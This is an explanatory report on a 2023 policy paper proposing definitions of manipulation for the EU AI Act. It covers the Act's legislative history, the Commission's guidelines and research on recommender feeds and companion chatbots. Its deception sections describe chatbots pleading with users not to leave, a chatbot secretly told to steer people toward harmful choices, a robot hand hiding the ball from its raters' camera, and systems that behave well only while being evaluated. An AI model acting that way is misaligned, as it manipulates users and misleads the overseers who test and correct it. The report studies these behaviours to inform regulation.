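# Defining AI manipulation for the EU AI Act: the proposal by Franklin, Tomei and Gorman

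## The 2023 paper and the law it set out to clarify

*Strengthening the EU AI Act*, by Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, is a short policy paper on the wording of the European Union's ban on manipulative AI. Matija Franklin worked at University College London, Philip Moreira Tomei at the organisation Pax Machina and Rebecca Gorman at the company Aligned AI. They wrote the paper for legislators and published it in August 2023, while the EU institutions were still negotiating the Artificial Intelligence Act. They define each of the main terms in the ban, taking most of the definitions from psychology or AI research, and make some requests to widen the ban.

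Franklin, Tomei and Gorman worked from the version of the AI Act that the European Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023. It prohibited AI systems that use "subliminal", "purposefully manipulative" or "deceptive" techniques, and systems that exploit people's weaknesses, including their "personality traits". The Parliament had defined none of these terms, although Franklin and colleagues counted six uses of "personality traits" in the amendments. Without definitions, a company that runs a video feed cannot work out whether its way of holding viewers' attention is legal, and an inspector cannot work out when to fine it.

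### Article 5

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it directly binds companies and public bodies in every member state. It sorts uses of AI by risk. Most uses pose little or no risk and come with few duties, while high-risk uses, such as software that sifts job applications, come with heavier ones. Article 5 bans practices whose risk lawmakers considered unacceptable. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

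This report concerns the first two entries on that list. Article 5(1)(a) bans harmful manipulation and deception, and Article 5(1)(b) bans the harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities.

### From the 2021 proposal to the final Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021. Its version of point (a) covered only subliminal techniques that were meant to distort a person's behaviour and were likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Its version of point (b) protected groups who were vulnerable because of age or disability.

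*Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) examined that proposal using cognitive psychology. The 2023 paper grew out of this article, which Franklin and Gorman wrote with Hal Ashton, also of University College London, and Stuart Armstrong. They asked what manipulation by algorithms consists of, who is vulnerable to it and what counts as harm, and found the Commission's answer too narrow on each point. They included techniques known from behavioural science as well as subliminal ones. They treated measurable psychological differences between people as vulnerabilities that a system can exploit. They also added harm to a person's time and to the right to an "un-manipulated opinion" to the physical and psychological harm already covered.

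The same ideas appear as five recommendations in *The EU’s AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, a post on OECD.AI, the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development:

- The Act should acknowledge non-subliminal techniques that materially distort behaviour.
- It should regulate experiments that materially alter people's behaviour without their informed consent.
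- Auditors should look for "sludge", meaning design that steers people for the designer's benefit instead of their own.
- Psychometric differences (differences on psychological scales) should count as vulnerabilities if someone measures and exploits them.
- The list of harms should include harm to a person's time and autonomy.

The case for the first recommendation rests partly on a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, in which the effect of subliminal stimuli was small and statistically insignificant. If that finding holds, the Commission had proposed to ban a technique that hardly works, while recommender systems, which choose what people see from detailed records of their past behaviour, could continue largely unchanged. The recommendation on experiments is harder to defend as a rule about manipulation, because it would cover a great deal of ordinary product design. Online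 services constantly test versions of a page on users and keep whichever gets more clicks, and the post compares the consent it recommends for such tests to the consent that medical researchers must obtain.

In June 2023 the Parliament widened both bans. In point (a) it added purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques, protected groups as well as individuals, and made it enough that a technique distorted behaviour, even if nobody intended it to. It also required the technique to impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, and it exempted approved therapy. In point (b) it added personality traits and people's social or economic situation. Two of these changes, the wider range of techniques and the mention of personality, resemble what Franklin and his co-authors had asked for in 2022. But other critics had also called for something broader than "subliminal", and the resemblance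 is no evidence that the 2022 article influenced anyone.

The Parliament and the governments of the member states then settled the final Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024.

| | Commission's proposal (2021) | Parliament's draft (June 2023) | Final Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques in point (a) | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | As in the Parliament's draft |
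| Distortion of behaviour | Must be the aim | Aim or effect | Aim or effect |
| Harm | Physical or psychological; likely | Significant; likely | Significant; reasonably likely |
| Vulnerabilities in point (b) | Age, physical or mental disability | Any, including those from personality traits, social or economic situation, age, physical or mental ability | Age, disability, specific social or economic situation |

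Most of the Parliament's wording for point (a) survived, although the exemption for therapy moved from the article to the explanatory recitals. Point (b) changed more. The Parliament had written an open list of vulnerabilities, with personality traits as one example. The final list is closed and does not include personality. The negotiators removed the undefined term, which is the opposite of what the paper had recommended.

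The Act left the three kinds of technique undefined. Vagueness therefore remained a common complaint after its approval. *Protecting Consumers from the Dark*, in The Regulatory Review, reports legal scholar Mark Leiser's view that some "dark patterns", deceptive designs that steer users' choices, could still escape the law.

### The paper's six tasks

The paper appeared between the Parliament's vote and the final text. In it, Franklin and colleagues set out to do six things: review ways of defining personality traits; extend the ban on manipulating behaviour to cover manipulating preferences; define subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques; distinguish exploiting individuals from exploiting groups; define an informed decision; and define "therapeutic purposes".

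In their conclusion, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman present the new concepts as aids to understanding the Act and say they do not want to change its goals. That is hard to reconcile with their request that lawmakers "expand its scope" and expressly prohibit the distortion of preferences. A legislator could accept the definition of a deceptive technique as a clarification, but a ban on distorting preferences would be new law, so the two kinds of proposal need separate arguments.

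Much of the paper consists of material selected from existing work. For subliminal techniques, for instance, the three authors adopt a definition from a study led by Juan Pablo Bermúdez, whom they also thank for comments. Two further posts on the OECD.AI blog discuss the same subject. *Vague concepts in the EU AI Act will not protect citizens* condenses the paper, keeping much of its wording but changing a few definitions; its definition of deception includes omissions as well as acts. *The therapeutic caveat* discusses only the exemption for therapy.

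### The four conditions of Article 5(1)(a)

The Act doesn't define manipulation, so the European Commission gave its own interpretation in guidelines on the prohibited practices. It broke the ban on manipulation into four conditions, and a practice is illegal only if it meets all of them. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the data protection think tank Future of Privacy Forum, goes through each condition in turn.

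1. Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. The ban binds providers, who develop systems or have them developed, as well as deployers, who use them in their own work.
2. The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, and they must take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
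4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person, to someone else or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

The guidelines also call for a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum counts this link as a fifth condition, which is sensible because a case could fail solely for lack of it.

"Material distortion" comes from an older consumer law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Under that directive, an authority has to show only that a practice was likely to influence the average consumer, not that it changed what anyone bought. The Commission reads the AI Act in a similar way and requires a substantial effect on behaviour rather than a minor influence. The average consumer is an awkward standard for AI systems, though, because they can write a different message for each person, and a message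 that would have little effect on most people may work very well on the one who receives it.

An authority also does not have to show that a company meant to manipulate anyone, because the effect is enough. But according to the recital on manipulation, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour if the cause lies outside the AI system. The Commission would also exempt a provider or deployer if the manipulation was incidental and the company had taken appropriate steps to prevent and reduce it.

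The harm condition probably narrows the ban the most. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and the recital includes harms that build up over time. To judge whether harm is significant, the Commission looks at how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it can be undone. The Danish regulator, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, says in its leaflet *Forbudt brug af AI* ("Prohibited use of AI") that the harm must be serious, either for the individual or because it affects many people. In one of the Commission's examples of legal use, a music service detects its listeners' moods and recommends songs to match, but avoids giving them too much depressing material. The service influences people through their emotions, but this is allowed because it causes no significant harm.

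Political persuasion is a more troubling case. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman were worried about systems that infer people's personalities from their data and use those inferences to sway votes. The Future of Privacy Forum observes that profiling for political targeting could have a significant effect on citizens without causing significant harm. If a regulator agreed, a campaign that used such profiling could meet the first three conditions and still be lawful under Article 5, however well anyone had defined the technique.

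Article 5(1)(b) has the same structure, except that the authority must show that the system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, rather than that it uses a certain kind of technique. The authority does not have to show that the system impairs an informed decision, but the conditions of material distortion and significant harm remain. The Commission's examples include an AI toy that keeps children playing by encouraging them to attempt increasingly risky challenges, and an algorithm that targets people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory loans and similar products. If both bans seem to fit, point (b) applies when the system targets one of the listed groups. Otherwise point (a) applies, and it can cover the exploitation of other weaknesses, including those of personality, if the system uses one of the three kinds of technique.

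### The law as of December 2026

Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission published its guidelines two days later. *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) describes the guidelines as non-binding and notes that authoritative interpretation belongs to the Court of Justice of the European Union. A company that follows the guidelines has good evidence of care, but a court may still read the Act differently.

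Fines for breaking Article 5 can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million.

Lawmakers have since added to the list of prohibited practices through the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. They banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026. Providers must now build in adequate technical safeguards before they sell such systems in the EU, and Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as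 examples. Unlike the manipulation ban, the new bans describe a forbidden output and, for adults, the consent that would make it lawful. An inspector can compare an image with that description without showing that anyone's behaviour changed or that significant harm followed.

National authorities do most of the enforcement, and a country may divide the work. According to its main guide to the prohibitions, *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*, Denmark's Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) supervises five of the bans, including those on manipulation, exploitation of vulnerabilities and social scoring, while the data protection authority handles those on crime prediction and biometric categorisation. The agency announced in September 2026, in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* ("First inspections of prohibited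 AI practices completed"), that it had finished its first round of inspections under Article 5. As of early December 2026, no regulator's decision or court judgment applying the ban on manipulation was publicly known.

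## Subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques

Article 5(1)(a) applies only to AI systems that use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. Franklin and colleagues proposed a definition for each of these terms. They took their definition of "subliminal" from design researchers at Imperial College London, based their definition of "manipulative" on a paper about machine learning, and wrote their own definition of "deceptive".

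### Subliminal techniques

In psychology, a subliminal stimulus is strong enough to affect what people do but too weak for them to notice. Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues (2023) draw on this idea in *What Is a Subliminal Technique?*, where their narrow definition covers techniques that aim to influence behaviour through a stimulus the person is not aware of. One experiment they describe used faint vibrations in the seat and seat belt to signal a car's energy use to the driver. Driving became more economical, even among drivers who reported not noticing the vibrations.

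The weakness of such stimuli was already an argument against the Commission's 2021 proposal. Bermúdez and colleagues add that any effects tend to fade within a tenth of a second, and that the stimuli seem to trigger only actions the person already intends. The threshold of awareness also differs between people and changes with tiredness, so an inspector could not say that a given stimulus is subliminal for everyone.

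The most famous demonstration of subliminal advertising is also unreliable. In 1957 James Vicary flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on a cinema screen for 1/3000 of a second at a time, and reported that popcorn sales rose by 57.7% and cola sales by 18.1%. Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann note in *Regulating AI* that other researchers have often challenged the result. They found no concrete evidence that AI systems had used subliminal stimuli to manipulate people, but they think AI could make the method more effective by adjusting the length and content of each flash to the individual viewer.

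The broad definition of Bermúdez and colleagues does not require a hidden stimulus. A technique that aims to influence someone's behaviour is subliminal if the person is likely to remain unaware of any of the following:

- the attempt to influence them;
- how the influence works;
- its effects on their decisions, or on how they form values and beliefs.

Personality-targeted advertising shows the difference between the narrow and broad definitions of subliminal techniques. In one study, researchers showed Facebook users adverts for make-up with a slogan that suited either extroverts or introverts. Adverts that matched the user's predicted personality led to 50% more purchases, although critics have questioned the study's methods. Users could see the adverts and knew what they were for, but they did not know that someone had chosen the slogan to suit their personality, so the technique is subliminal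 only under the broad definition.

Bermúdez and colleagues add a series of checks, most of which Franklin, Tomei and Gorman repeat. A company first asks whether its system predictably influences people's decisions. If it does, the company checks separately for each kind of unawareness. If it finds one, it asks whether the influence is distorting, meaning it significantly reduces people's ability to form their own values and beliefs or to act on them. If it is, the company then assesses whether the system raises the risk of harm to those people or to others.

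The make-up advert would probably pass the check for distortion, since an extrovert who sees a well-chosen slogan can still decide whether she wants make-up. Uber's messages to drivers are harder to judge. When drivers tried to finish their shifts, the company told some of them how close they were to an arbitrary earnings target, which made stopping feel like a loss. If the messages kept tired drivers on the road against their own interests, they could fail the checks for both distortion and harm.

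The drawback of the broad definition is that it could cover any advert or video feed, since few people can explain how these work on them. Bermúdez and colleagues accept that messages refined through repeated user testing and personalisation would count as subliminal, and rely on the later checks to clear the harmless ones. They wrote their definition, with funding from Huawei, as an ethical guide for design teams and not as a test of legal compliance. The draft they worked from banned only subliminal techniques, so that word had to cover every kind of covert influence.

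The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) nevertheless contain almost the same list. For the Commission, the person remains unaware of the influence, of how it works, or of its effects on decision-making or "value- and opinion-formation", where Bermúdez and colleagues wrote "value- and belief-formation". The Commission does not cite them at this point.

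Most of the Commission's examples would also meet the narrow definition: images shown too briefly to notice, sounds masked by other sounds, and touches too slight to register. Two examples go beyond that definition. The first is misdirection, where a system draws attention to some content so that the user overlooks the rest. The second is altering users' sense of time in ways that make them impatient or dependent, which a video feed could conceivably do even if everything on the screen were clearly visible.

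### Purposefully manipulative techniques

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Franklin and colleagues use the first three. They define a technique as purposefully manipulative if the system gains reward by aiming for an outcome through a specific action, and people are largely unaware of how the system is trying to change them.

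A system has an incentive to behave in a certain way if doing so increases its reward in training. For example, a recommender system might show a post, a₁, to a user whose current mood and tastes are s₁, and receive a reward, r₁, if the user engages with it. The post also changes the user's state slightly, to s₂, which affects the next reward, r₂. A system that maximises only r₁ has no incentive to cause this change, but one that maximises r₁ + r₂ + … has an incentive to move the user into a state in which later rewards are easier to get. Carroll and colleagues represent this as a path in a causal diagram, a₁ → s₂ → r₂, where the system has an incentive to control whatever lies between its action and its reward.

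A system may have an incentive and never learn to act on it, which is why intent matters. By intent, Carroll and colleagues do not mean a conscious purpose. They mean that people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective. For a more precise test, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman turn to Hal Ashton, who also worked on their 2022 article. A system intends an outcome, on Ashton's account, under four conditions:

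1. It could have acted differently.
2. It can detect whether the outcome has occurred.
3. It predicts that its action will lead to the outcome.
4. The outcome is to its advantage.

A video feed that maximises watch time easily meets these conditions for the outcome "the viewer keeps watching". It has other videos to choose from, records how long people stay, predicts which video will keep them watching and scores higher when they do. It is less clear whether the feed meets the conditions for the outcome "the viewer comes to prefer angrier videos", because it may have no measure of preferences, and any prediction about them may be hard to find in its parameters. Carroll and colleagues warn that such conditions are hard to verify without access to a system's objective and its internal model of the world.

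The definition leaves out harm, the fourth axis. For Carroll and colleagues, the main difficulty with harm is that any line between harmful and harmless influence depends on values, and people disagree about which changes in beliefs and preferences are bad. They give the example of software that chooses the order of maths exercises to improve learning. The software has an incentive to change what students believe and would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive. If the students don't know how it picks the exercises, it could meet the definition of a purposefully manipulative technique. A definition this broad is acceptable in a law that tests for harm separately, as Article 5 does.

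A bigger problem is that the paper's definition of manipulation overlaps with subliminal techniques. Under the broad definition, a technique is subliminal if the person is unaware of how the influence works, which is true of anyone who does not know how a system is trying to change them. Almost anything that met the paper's definition of manipulation would therefore already be subliminal, and a regulator would have little reason to also prove incentive and intent.

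The European Commission defines manipulative techniques as those designed or objectively aiming to influence or control behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy and free choice. A technique can be manipulative even if nobody intended it to be. The Commission, citing Carroll and colleagues, says a system may learn such techniques from its training data, or because they earn good ratings from the people who train it.

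The Commission's position is closer to the paper's than it seems, because Franklin and colleagues look for intent in the system rather than in the company behind it. Both also try to exclude accidental manipulation, but the Commission does not explain how to recognise the "merely incidental" manipulation it would exempt. Ashton's conditions could help. If a system repeatedly chooses an action it predicts will keep lonely users online, and gains from the result, its provider can hardly call the behaviour incidental.

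### Manipulation that people notice

Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that their definition handles guilt trips badly. Someone who says they will sit at home alone and miserable if a friend goes out is manipulating the friend, who knows exactly what is happening. Franklin et al. conclude that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation but sometimes fails, though they still keep it in the definition.

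Carroll and colleagues take a stricter view. They call an influence persuasion if people notice it and meaningfully assent to it, and coercion if people notice it but do not assent. The guilt trip fits neither category well. Coercion, on the account they cite, leaves the target with only one acceptable option, and the friend can still go out.

Companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, have made this a practical question. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues used a GPT model to hold short conversations with chatbots on six apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. After four replies they sent a farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 1,200 answers to these farewells, 200 per app, and sorted the manipulative tactics they found into six categories. Some answers played on the fear of missing out or implied that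 leaving would hurt the chatbot. Others pressed the user with questions or ignored the goodbye.

A chatbot might plead with a user to stay, saying it will be hurt if they leave. The user reads every word, so the plea is not subliminal in the narrow sense. It might be in the broad sense, if users do not realise how the plea influences them or how much longer they stay because of it.

A transcript alone cannot show whether a chatbot's plea for a user to stay is purposefully manipulative. If the company trained the chatbot to lengthen conversations, there is an incentive, and using the same tactic in response to many different farewells would suggest intent. It is less clear whether the plea is covert, because the user can see the plea but may not see the commercial aim behind it, and the definition does not specify which of the two the user must be aware of.

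The chatbot's plea would not meet the paper's definition of deception if it only led to a few more minutes of chat, because the definition also requires that significant harm be likely. In everyday language, though, "deceptive" is the most obvious word for the plea, since it suggests that the chatbot wants company when its objective may be longer sessions.

Recital 29, in the Act's explanatory preamble, extends the ban to influence that people are aware of but cannot control or resist. The European Commission applies this to both manipulative and deceptive techniques. The Commission also gives the example of a companion app that uses emotional cues to make users dependent on it, with potentially severe psychological harm. A guilt trip can therefore fall under Article 5 without being hidden. The authority would instead have to show that the user could not resist, which is hard to show when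 most users eventually log off.

An experiment with a manipulative chatbot indicates how much manipulation depends on being covert. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, asked 488 people to seek advice from a chatbot secretly instructed to steer them towards a harmful conclusion, such as that they should make high-risk financial decisions. About half of them saw a warning after the third reply. The screen then marked manipulative passages and offered explanations of the tactic and the hidden incentive. On a 100-point scale, beliefs moved 15.30 points towards the chatbot's objective without these disclosures and 3.30 points with them, a reduction of 78%.

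That supports Franklin, Tomei and Gorman's view that covertness is a good but imperfect proxy. Most of the influence, but not quite all, disappeared once people could see it. Participants who saw the disclosures still did not resist in about 40% of their messages. Their opinion of the chatbot's ethics fell further than their intention to follow its advice, and Smith and colleagues note that a person may recognise manipulation and still do what the chatbot suggests. The participants had only just met the chatbot and sent it at most ten messages. Someone who has confided in a companion chatbot for months may find a warning much easier to ignore.

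The disclosures in the experiment relied on the chatbot's own record of the tactics it had chosen. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed with each other only moderately, and an automated classifier hardly agreed with them at all. A regulator with only chat logs would face the same difficulty.

### Deceptive techniques

Franklin and colleagues define deception as an intentional act by an AI system that creates a false or misleading impression of its goals, capabilities, operations or effects. The act must aim to materially distort a user's understanding, preferences or behaviour, in a way likely to cause significant harm to the user or others. They list five forms:

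- misrepresenting or hiding the system's goals, so that they appear to match the user's;
- giving false, incomplete or misleading information about its capabilities or limits;
- hiding or manipulating its outputs or effects so as to mislead;
- misrepresenting what it does or does not know;
- changing its behaviour during monitoring or evaluation, so that its usual operation looks different from what it is.

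Article 5(1)(a) already requires material distortion and significant harm as separate conditions, so the definition doesn't need to repeat them. If a shopping assistant says that it compares every retailer but shows only those that pay commission, and a customer loses five euros, most people would say that it deceived the customer. The definition excludes this case because the harm is too small. Article 5 would not prohibit the practice either way, so the repetition matters little there, but it makes the definition hard to use anywhere else.

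Requiring an aim is a more serious problem. Article 5 covers techniques that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, so a definition that requires an aim would narrow the ban. The shorter definition in *Vague concepts in the EU AI Act will not protect citizens* partly avoids this. It still requires an intentional act or omission, but the false impression only has to be capable of distorting behaviour and causing harm.

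The paper's examples do not fit its definition well either. In one, people trained a simulated robot hand by rating its attempts to pick up a ball, and it learned to block the camera's view of the ball, which made it look successful. In another, systems learned to recognise when they were being evaluated and suspended unwanted behaviour until the evaluation ended. Both examples involve deceiving the people who trained or tested the system, whereas the definition refers to distorting a *user's* understanding. The simulated hand also caused no significant harm, which is another element of the definition.

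Article 5 can still apply when an AI system deceives an evaluator, because the article refers to any person and to harm to others. If a system hides dangerous behaviour during a test, the tester may approve it when they would otherwise have rejected it, and the public may be harmed. The European Commission uses this example, calls such behaviour particularly dangerous because it defies human oversight, and says that the ban may apply if significant harm is reasonably likely.

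Its wording is also very close to the paper's. In both texts, the system learns to identify when it is "under evaluation" and temporarily halts the undesired behaviour, "only to resume" it "once the evaluation period is over". Both cite Lehman and colleagues' (2020) collection of anecdotes from research on digital evolution, and both references name the same six authors before "et al.". Two people are unlikely to have written this sentence independently. But the OECD.AI post contains it too, and the Commission, which consulted academics, companies and civil society on the guidelines, may have taken it from a submission or some other text. The Commission's footnotes to its analysis of Article 5(1)(a) cite Lehman and Carroll, but neither Franklin's paper nor Bermúdez's.

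The Commission defines deceptive techniques more simply, as those that present false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour in a way that undermines their autonomy. Its main example is a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to carry out a scam. As with manipulation, no human has to intend the deception.

False statements that a chatbot makes by mistake, known as hallucinations, are harder to classify. The Commission suggests that they may not count as deceptive if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman would presumably exclude them for lack of intent. But Carroll and colleagues discuss the possibility that language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong because human raters approved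 confident answers without noticing the errors. If so, the false statement may be an accident, but the model learned the confident tone because it persuaded people.

### Rival definitions and the charge that the ban is too narrow

Zhong and colleagues distinguish manipulation from deception differently. They say manipulation distorts the *form* of a person's judgement, meaning how the person reaches a decision, while deception distorts its *content* by supplying false information. Either may lead to an outcome that is not in the person's best interests. Zhong and colleagues illustrate manipulation with five mental shortcuts from psychology that a system could exploit, such as judging how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype.

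This handles the guilt trip better, because emotional pressure can distort a decision whether or not the person notices it. The regulator also doesn't have to establish what the system intended. However, Zhong and colleagues define deception too narrowly. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to stop another person from boarding a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. Because the information is true, Zhong and colleagues could at most call this manipulation. The paper and the Commission both cover misleading impressions as well as false ones.

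Legal scholars still argue that the ban covers too little. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, discusses a Belgian man who killed himself in 2023 after six weeks of intensive conversations with a chatbot called Eliza, which had reportedly reinforced his despair. Krook keeps intention and incentive from Franklin, Tomei and Gorman's components of manipulation but replaces covertness with deniability, meaning that the manipulator must be able to deny what it is doing. A companion chatbot that pleads with its user fits this condition, because its maker can always say that the chatbot was only being friendly.

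Krook doubts that Article 5 would have applied to the Eliza case, because an authority would have to prove purposeful manipulation and separate the chatbot's influence from the man's existing illness. The objection about purpose rests partly on a recital from the Parliament's draft, and the European Commission has since clarified that Article 5 does not require human intent. The Commission also lists chatbots that encourage self-harm among its examples of physical harm. Proving causation would still be difficult under any definition of a technique.

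Krook is also sceptical of the Act's duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI system. People become attached to chatbots they know are artificial, and in one study, funded by Meta, such labels increased users' trust. An AI label also does not help a lonely user recognise when a chatbot is guilt-tripping them. These points are compatible with the results of Smith and colleagues, who used disclosures that identified the chatbot's tactic and what it stood to gain.

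Boine (2025), in *The AI Act Manipulation Gap*, calls the provisions "critically under-inclusive" and objects to their focus on subliminal techniques and purposeful manipulation. She proposes defining manipulation as "using someone as a means against themselves". This would plausibly cover an AI companion that uses a user's affection to discourage them from leaving when they want to, and a regulator would not have to prove that anything was hidden. It might also cover a fitness app that uses a man's vanity to get him out of bed when he wants to stay in it, so a regulator would still have to decide which of his wishes counts as his own.

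## Preferences, psychological traits and vulnerable people

Franklin and colleagues wanted the ban to protect people's preferences as well as their behaviour. They also wanted to replace "personality traits" with a much broader category.

### The argument for protecting preferences

The paper defines a preference as any mental process, whether conscious and reflective or unconscious and automatic, that leads someone to like or dislike something. The definition covers tastes, attitudes and probably many political opinions. People may state their preferences or reveal them through what they do. Recommender systems mostly learn revealed preferences, while chatbots trained on human ratings learn stated ones.

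The case for protecting preferences has four steps:

1. Preferences and behaviour cause each other. People who like running go running, and people who take up running may come to like it.
2. A system that learns someone's preferences adjusts what it shows them. This affects their behaviour and so, in turn, their preferences.
3. A change in preferences at one time, T1, can lead to harmful behaviour at a much later time, T2.
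4. A ban that looks only at behaviour may therefore miss what happened at T1.

In an invented example, a man watches personal finance videos and would like 20% of them to be about high-risk trading. Trading videos hold people's attention for longer, so the service always shows him 10 percentage points more of them than he would like. Each week, his taste moves halfway towards what he sees.

| Week | Share he would like at the start | Share the service shows | Share he would like at the end |
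|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 35% | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| 10 | 65% | 75% | 70% |

At the end of each week, the recommendations are within five points of what he wants, so the service seems to be following his taste. A year later he inherits €50,000 and loses most of it on a trade he would once have thought reckless. The ten weeks of videos are T1 and the trade is T2.

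The example also suggests that the second step is too strong, because a service can learn a preference without changing it. If the service had shown him exactly the 20% he wanted, his taste would have stayed the same. The change comes from the extra ten percentage points, which the service adds because they increase watch time.

The paper's proposed ban covers only systems that "purposefully and materially" manipulate or distort preferences. The service in the example is designed to increase watch time, and the man's new taste may be a side effect. Many such feedback loops could therefore fall outside the ban, even though they are the paper's main reason for protecting preferences. Article 5 is broader in this respect because it also covers effects.

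### Evidence from recommender systems

The best recent evidence that feeds can change attitudes comes from an experiment on X. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed made users' political views more conservative. Compared with users who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that matter to Republicans, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

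Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. That resembles the T1/T2 gap, since an earlier influence continued to affect what people saw. But users had chosen their original feeds themselves, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

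The experiment gives less support to the claim that learning people's preferences changes those preferences. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts for Democrats as well as for Republicans and independents, so the shift in opinion need not have come from learning individual tastes. Using the algorithm for seven weeks also had no detectable effect on which party people supported or how they felt about the other side.

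Shorter exposure may have very little effect. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants in total. In three of them, people chose up to five videos on gun control or the minimum wage. One recommender mostly offered videos from the same side as the last one watched, while the other offered an equal mix of both sides. The slanted recommender changed what people watched and for how long, but had no substantial effect on their political attitudes. Sessions lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues could not rule out effects from long-term exposure or on small, vulnerable groups.

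The content a feed promotes may matter as well as how long people use it. In another experiment on X, a browser extension moved posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes and partisan animosity up or down the feed, which affected people's hostility towards the other party. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain suggested that this helps explain the mixed results, because changing a feed's ideological slant often does little, while changing the amount of animosity in it has a measurable effect.

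Two other studies examined the feedback loop. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) modelled rankings that respond to users' activity, and tested the model in simulations and in experiments with hundreds of people. It found that rewarding engagement and personalization increased extremism and polarization. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign for a social good. The recommender learned from people's behaviour during the campaign and changed their feeds, and the platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended.

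The campaign study also shows why lasting changes in behaviour are weak evidence of changed preferences. People may behave differently because their preferences have changed or because the system now offers them different things. A regulator with only click records could easily mistake one for the other.

### Telling distortion from ordinary learning

Suppose a music service plays a listener more jazz than she asks for, and after a year she loves it. Few people would call this distortion, even though the service has changed her preferences, perhaps on purpose, by the same process that gave the man his taste for trading videos.

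In their earlier post, *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, Franklin and Gorman acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether a system is learning preferences or steering them. An algorithm might have given a user helpful information, briefly altered their mood or changed what they want from life, and the behavioural data could look the same. They call for a "science of preferences" to tell these cases apart. They also object to companies treating clicks as preferences, since a teenage girl who looks at posts about depression does not want to become more depressed.

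An experiment can measure how much a feed changes people's attitudes, but only relative to another feed. A chronological feed also influences people, by favouring whoever posts most often, so it is not a neutral baseline.

Another approach is to ask whether the influence serves a goal that the person chose. Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, would allow people to use AI to change their own habits, such as smoking, provided they know about the techniques and agree to them. This would allow the music service if the listener had asked it to broaden her taste. The approach works less well if a system has already changed the person's goals. By the tenth week, the man in the example would say he wants trading videos, so a regulator would have to ask what he wanted at the start.

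The European Commission looks mainly at the method of influence. Its guidelines classify personalised recommendations as lawful persuasion if the algorithm is transparent and users have control over it. An inspector can check whether a control works much more easily than whether a preference has been distorted, although many users may never use the control.

A harm test would also exclude the jazz example from the ban. The paper's proposed ban on distorting preferences has no such test, so whether the music service broke the law would depend entirely on the meaning of "distort". The shorter version of the paper, *Vague concepts in the EU AI Act will not protect citizens*, limits the ban to distortion that is likely to cause significant harm. This limit makes the ban easier to defend but gives up some of the protection in the original proposal. A system could legally change people's tastes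 gradually as long as nobody could yet foresee serious harm.

### How far the final Act covers preferences

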